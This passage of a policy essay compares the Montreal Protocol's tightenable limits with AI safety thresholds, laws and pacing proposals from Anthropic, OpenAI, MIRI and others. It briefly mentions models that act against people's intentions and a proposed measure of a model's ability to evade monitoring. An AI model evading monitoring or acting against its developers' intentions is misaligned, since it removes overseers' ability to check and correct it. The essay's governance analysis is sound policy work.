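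METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2. The new pace is less than twice that (2.4), so METR's central figures fall short of Anthropic's threshold. A pace of 3, which METR said would not have surprised it, would exceed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nonetheless wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

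*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the securities filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than by what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

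Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which the policy allows because it refers to progress that Anthropic can "observe or expect". This counts in Anthropic's favour, because evidence of faster progress comes from finished models, and by the time it is clear, the research that produced them is over.

The forecast's weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including predictions for future models, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR saw only what Anthropic agreed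 to show it, whereas any laboratory with suitable instruments can measure CFC-11 in the air.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its plan, it is to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for threats, test its models' alignment and its own safeguards more thoroughly, and have an outside expert review its risk reports. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company announced at the end of November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposes legislation. The plan for this threshold does not require such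 a pause, but the policy leaves Anthropic free to choose one and, presumably, to end it. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

### Legal thresholds and who can change them

GovAI notes that companies' frameworks were a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The EU and California also set compute thresholds, which are simpler to apply than a judgement about what a model can do. The table compares the rules for changing each threshold.

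| Threshold | Who can change it | On what evidence | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy | Its board, after consulting the oversight trust | None specified | None, but the new text must be public by the day it takes effect |
| OpenAI's framework | Its leadership, advised by an internal safety group | None specified | None |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The company | None specified | None |
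| EU, 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Technological change, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware | Three months for objections, which can become six |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | The state legislature | Yearly recommendations from a state department | The usual legislative timetable |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

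This AI threshold has the rules closest to a Montreal adjustment, because the Commission can change the figure without new legislation. National parliaments do not have to ratify the change, and it binds every developer that sells in the EU. Article 51 of the Act calls for the Commission to change the figure when it no longer reflects the state of the art, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Developers could argue for raising it because ordinary models now exceed it, while others could argue for lowering it because smaller training runs now produce dangerous models.

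Both arguments can be right. If training efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched three years later with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold. A fixed compute threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models, even while it covers more models each year because companies keep training larger ones. The Protocol's limits don't have this problem, since a tonne of CFC-11 does as much damage now as it did in 1987.

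Europe's delays have concerned other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Only Parliament and the Council can amend the dates, because they are in the Act itself. The proposal did not change the compute threshold. The duties attached to the threshold had applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaching them began a year later.

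California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is covered in the EU but not in California. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any updates to the legislature. It must consider scientific developments, thresholds used elsewhere and whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered. The department's recommendations, like those of the Protocol's expert panels, are not binding. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the compute figure by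 regulation from 2027.

The Californian law also requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A company can still loosen its framework, but it must publish its reasons. This requirement may not cover the thresholds described above. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to the Californian and European rules. If only the separate document is legally binding, a company could weaken its voluntary thresholds without having to justify the change to the state.

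## Whether AI thresholds could be built to tighten

A company that writes its own thresholds can also weaken them, but nothing about AI requires companies to write their own. Four proposals from the past thirteen months would replace or supplement company-written thresholds. In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a US law under which the government could block dangerous models. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), then assessed a measure that OpenAI had suggested for such limits. The oldest and strictest proposal is the *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,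 a draft treaty of November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in training.

Whether any of these limits would tighten as the ozone limits did depends first on the unit they use.

### A unit that keeps its meaning

As algorithms improve, models below a fixed compute threshold can become more capable, whereas a limit in ODP-tonnes still represents the same potential ozone depletion. In 2024, researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given ability had halved about every eight months since 2012. In Anthropic's example, where efficiency triples every year, the computation needed would halve every 7.6 months.

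If the halving time is h months, a threshold that is meant to catch the same abilities after t months must fall to

original threshold × (1/2)^(t/h).

If the computation needed to train a given model halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years, and a threshold must fall by the same proportion to keep covering that model. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would drop to 1.25 × 10²⁵. If the legislature doesn't change it, a developer can stay just under the threshold and still train a model that would have taken nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations two years earlier.

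| Computation needed halves every | What 10²⁶ operations buy after two years, in old operations | Threshold that is equally strict after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 7.6 months | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 months | 64 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is hypothetical, but AI progress has sped up. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop that used to take two years now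 takes less than three and a half months.

That is not a halving time for computation, because training with more computation also lowers the loss, but it does suggest that a rate estimated from older models is out of date. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

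This is already affecting fixed thresholds. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). Some of these models advanced the state of the art. Unless later fine-tuning pushed their totals above 10²⁶, California's compute test misses some of the world's most capable models in its first year.

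AI models also use computation after training, when they answer questions. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws were relying on the size of the training run just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering. A threshold on training computation does not count the computation used for that reasoning.

Legislators could write a falling threshold into the law, as the 1987 treaty did with its later cuts. The threshold would then fall every year unless legislators voted to stop it. A schedule based on the wrong rate would still help. If it assumed an eight-month halving time and the true one was four months, the threshold would be eight times too high after two years, compared with 64 times too high if it had stayed fixed.

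### Measuring ability instead of computation

Pachocki suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, usually expressed as perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between as it predicts each piece of text, so a better model has a lower figure. This would solve the problem of improving algorithms, because a more efficient training run would produce a lower perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was the right metric but, for this reason, thought it much better than computation alone.

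Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains.

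Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A CFC maker could not lower its product's ODP score in this way. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

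When the limits on CFCs pushed firms towards HCFCs and then HFCs, the parties to the Montreal Protocol listed the replacements too. Kaplan similarly proposes that developers also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. But the parties could combine chemicals because each one's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) measured the same kind of damage. There is no agreed way to weigh a model's ability to evade monitoring against how much it speeds up AI research. Even a single score for overall ability has no natural scale. A rise from 127 to 137 need not be the same size as a rise from 137 to 147, because the spacing depends on the statistical model used to calculate the score.

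Time is a more stable unit, and a fixed waiting period gets stricter as progress speeds up, without anyone having to vote on it. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. If a company normally needs twelve months for each generation, a two-month wait makes the cycle 17% longer. If AI later cuts the cycle to three months, the same wait makes it 67% longer.

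The calculation assumes that progress stops during the wait, but researchers could keep working with older models. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable. A company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that no single step triggered a wait.

### What developers could sell instead

Du Pont could sell CFC substitutes because its customers wanted refrigerators and clean circuit boards, and didn't care whether the chemicals contained chlorine. AI customers pay for a model's abilities, which are also what the thresholds are meant to contain. A developer can sell a model with better safeguards, but these mostly protect other people, so customers have limited reason to pay more for them.

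Amodei argues that safety practices can bring a different kind of reward by attracting recruits. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few such messages. He is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sets an example by staying at the front, which also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. The reward probably works for practices that require little sacrifice, but it seems unlikely to make up for a long delay.

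*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposes something closer to a substitute. Companies would have to disclose how they use their computation, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%, which gives it 2.7 times as much computation to sell. The company could do this without losing customers to a better model only if the cap also covered its competitors.

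Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's current computation, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. But the amount of research allowed would rise as the company's computation grew. Suppose a company has 100 units of computation and uses 64 for capabilities research. The cap cuts this to 15. If the company's total doubles every year, it has 400 units after two years and may use 60 for research, almost as much as before the cap. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by measuring cuts against a past year's level. An AI cap could do the same, although the fastest-growing companies would object, as India did over HFCs.

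The cap would also need a definition of capabilities research that companies could not evade by renaming their work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) points out that the simplest and safest definition would count everything an AI company does. It favors a narrower definition that leaves room for safety research and for outside access to models, but would rather wrongly include an activity than wrongly exclude it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did the reverse when they exempted all quarantine treatment, and some countries now classify soil fumigation as quarantine.

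Any of these schemes is easier to negotiate while only a few companies can train the strongest models, which may not last. If a model costs $100 million to train and the computation it needs halves every eight months, training one of the same ability would cost $12.5 million after two years and $1.6 million after four, even if chips get no cheaper. CFC production never spread this way. A government that lowered its compute threshold to keep up would cover more and more small developers, some of them very hard to supervise.

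For now, smaller developers depend partly on the leaders. They can train cheaper models on a leading model's answers (distillation) or copy the leaders' methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American limits would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This is an advantage over the ozone case, where cuts in one country did nothing to reduce production elsewhere. Its size depends on how much Chinese developers achieve on their own.

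### Measurement that does not rely on the companies

Anybody can test a model once a company releases it. Outsiders can't test an internal model, which is a bit like CFC-11 sealed in foam, where air measurements don't detect it. They learned about three such models, from August, September and November, because Anthropic chose to include them in charts it published in December 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, according to 机器之心.

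Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access employees have. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs employee, points out in the newsletter post *AI* that bank regulators work in a similar way. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for them to monitor: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computation.

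Evaluators could observe far more than the air-sampling station on Jeju can detect. But the station operates without needing China's permission, whereas Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement, so the legal requirement matters more than how close the access is. Even with full access, the evaluators may struggle to measure what models can do. METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes their abilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

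MIRI's draft instead relies on inspectors to track where AI chips are and check what they are being used for. Large data centres need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so governments might detect an undeclared one without the owner's help. That would reveal how much computing power a country had, but inspectors would need access to find out whether the data centre was being used to train a model or serve customers.

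The CFC-11 and HFC-23 cases suggest that measurements also need to be compared with a clear rule. A cap on computation would be a clear rule, like the outright ban on CFC-11. Amodei's test for blocking a model, an "unacceptable risk to the public", depends more on judgement, like the duty to destroy HFC-23 where practicable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that its use can avoid disputed judgements, given the current science of risk assessment.

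In September, Amodei was considering both a cap on the computation used for capabilities research and thresholds based on ability. According to Parekh, he now prefers the thresholds despite that difficulty, because they reward companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows them down. Lifland prefers the cap. The choice depends on whether anyone can yet tell a safe model from an unsafe one well enough to base a limit on the difference. If not, a cruder limit that inspectors can check is better.

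### Expert panels and a date for deciding

Two international panels already summarise evidence on AI. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025, which has 40 members and reports each year to a dialogue among governments. Neither panel recommends particular policies.

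Neither the Protocol's panels nor the AI panels set limits, but the Protocol's panels answer precise questions for a meeting that can change them, while the AI panels report to meetings with no limits to change. Governments could fix part of this with little effort. For example, they could ask the AI panels how little computation a developer now needs to train a model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon, and require a vote on the threshold within a few months of the answer.

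An AI panel would be harder to staff than the ozone technology panel, which could at first do without the CFC producers. The companies that would have to obey the AI limits hold much of the relevant knowledge. The panel could draw on large customers, security firms and independent evaluators, but they often know less than the developers about what the next model will do.

The ozone timetable would also be too slow for AI. An adjustment has usually taken 14 to 16 months to go from proposal to binding limit. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the proposed threshold would be three to four times too lenient by the time it took effect. The EU Commission's procedure is faster, and an agency that could tighten a limit at once and seek approval afterwards would be faster still.

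### Chips as leverage, and the limits of payment

Trade in advanced AI chips could have the same role that trade in CFCs had in the ozone treaty. A few countries control the most important steps in making the chips, and developers elsewhere want to buy them. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

A country could escape the ozone trade ban by joining the treaty or by meeting its limits. American export controls, by contrast, restrict China's access to chips without offering it an agreement to join, so they slow a competitor but give it little reason to accept a limit. To work as the ozone ban did, the controls would have to ease for countries that accepted limits and inspections. That would mean selling chips to a rival and trusting inspectors to notice if it misused them.

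The leverage also weakens over time, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong incentive to make its own. The seller's own firms may oppose a chip ban because they would lose sales, whereas enforcing the ozone ban would have protected members' own producers. Parekh describes Amodei and Jensen Huang, who heads the American chipmaker Nvidia, as having been on opposite sides over China all year.

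The Protocol's payments have an even weaker equivalent among the leading AI states. The Multilateral Fund could pay for a factory conversion because engineers could calculate the extra cost, but no one can reliably estimate what a country loses by delaying more powerful AI. Part of the loss is also relative: if two governments each want to be ahead of the other, no payment can give both what they want.

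Countries that do not build frontier models have little to give up now, and members of an agreement could offer them access to the strongest permitted models in exchange for joining and allowing inspections. This resembles the bargain with India and China in 1990.

### Who could change each limit

The table shows who could change the limits in each proposal. Kaplan's reply contains measures rather than limits, so its entries depend on who adopts the measures.

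| Proposal | Who may tighten | Who may loosen | If talks between countries fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's law | An agency, which could lengthen the wait; states, through stricter rules | Congress | The law still binds companies in the United States |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The companies | The companies | Companies can continue, but with no enforcer |
| Kaplan's measures | Whoever adopts them | Whoever adopts them | Companies can still publish the figures |
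| MIRI's draft treaty | Member governments | Member governments, in practice including both the United States and China | No limit takes effect |

The limits in Amodei's outline would be the easiest to tighten, and because they would be law, no company could loosen them on its own. He wants to give an agency discretion to increase the 60–90 day wait "substantially", but he does not ask for a power to shorten it. He also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could set stricter rules, as the Protocol's parties can.

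But it is not yet a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and a bill would need either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

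In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait "as an experiment". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Anthropic could also drop the wait, which is the same weakness its other thresholds have.

Critics mainly object to the length of the 14-day wait. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate today's from one that nobody can stop. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days, and only if nothing else progressed in the meantime. In Lifland's model, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, assuming the wait started in January 2027 and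 applied to every improvement, however small. Both delays are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland nonetheless welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it gives Anthropic practice. The modest ozone cuts of 1987 also led to larger ones, but the treaty already had rules for changing them.

Altman and Brockman's limits are meant to loosen over time, unlike the Protocol's. They would start at some level of ability and rise as developers proved their safeguards sufficient. A limit that rises only on proof stays where it is when the proof is missing, so a deadlock would favour caution. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) therefore goes a bit too far in reading the plan as a fancy way of having no limits at all. The more serious gap is that OpenAI names no government role and no means of enforcement, as Parekh notes. Kaplan describes Pachocki's related plan as one that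 companies would adopt individually. Each could then decide for itself that its proof was good enough.

In a separate post, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki went further and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder. If such a body had to approve each increase in their limits, the limits would meet the condition that no company can loosen them alone.

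MIRI's draft agreement deals most directly with the problem of using computation as the unit. Besides capping computation, it would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the ban worked, better algorithms would no longer erode the cap. But the ban would also be the hardest rule to enforce, because algorithm research needs far less equipment than a large training run. MIRI's researchers accept that advances in AI could weaken the plan and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

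A limit could combine the better parts of these proposals. The threshold would fall each year by default, and an agency could speed up the decline on its own. Raising the threshold would require a vote in the legislature and published evidence. But legislators may start with a very lenient number if they know a mistake will be hard to undo. Exemptions can make a lenient start less tempting, but the methyl bromide case shows that they need a cap from the start.

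### Whether Montreal is a good model for AI

People who see the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI can point out that its parties knew little in 1987. Their first cut was far too small, but they got the procedure for revising it right. On this view, governments should stop waiting for the correct AI threshold and agree on a modest one that they can tighten.

Like Du Pont in the 1980s, Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for rules that would cover their competitors. Shared rules can keep companies that accept limits from being at a disadvantage to those that don't, as they did in the ozone case.

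The comparison is weaker because limits on AI may also take away its benefits. Chemists could replace CFC-12 without giving up refrigeration, but a government that blocks a model's dangerous abilities may also block some of the medical research the model could have done. Amodei writes that AI can bring great good and great ill because it captures the power of cognition, "much like the human mind itself", and that the same systems will be among the best defences against misuse.

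This objection is strong against a cap on ability but weaker against a threshold that triggers safeguards, which lets people keep using the model. The closest ozone precedent for such a threshold is the feedstock exemption, which assumed that almost nothing would escape. Developers who promise to contain a dangerous model make a similar assumption. The record on feedstocks is a reason to require independent measurement of leaks before relying on that assumption.

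Competition between states is the harder problem. A country that kept using CFCs saved money but did not gain power over its neighbours. In the ten-country example, one country that stays out lowers the others' gain from 5 to 4, which they can tolerate. But if one state could use a lead in AI to dominate the rest, a single defection could destroy everything the agreement was meant to protect. An AI agreement would therefore need much faster detection of violations than the ozone treaty had. Scientists first published evidence of the new CFC-11 emissions about six years after they began.

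Amodei concludes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland considers the same rivalry but would pause as soon as possible. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot do it alone. He would use the pause to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a deal such as MIRI's. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

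The main disagreement is over how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two is enough, an American law might gain most of the time needed, and the lack of a treaty would matter less. If it takes a decade, national limits are mainly useful as preparation for international ones, which is why Lifland and his colleagues suggest starting with domestic limits. The ozone history supports starting there, but it doesn't suggest that other countries would follow quickly, since European governments resisted matching the American ban on CFC aerosols for years.

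*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody has settled what pacing AI means in practice, so opponents can attack things its supporters do not want and supporters can promise benefits it would not bring. Leicht expects governments to try it anyway, perhaps after a run of harmful incidents, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol's negotiators had at least defined consumption, the baseline and the unit before they argued about the percentage cut.
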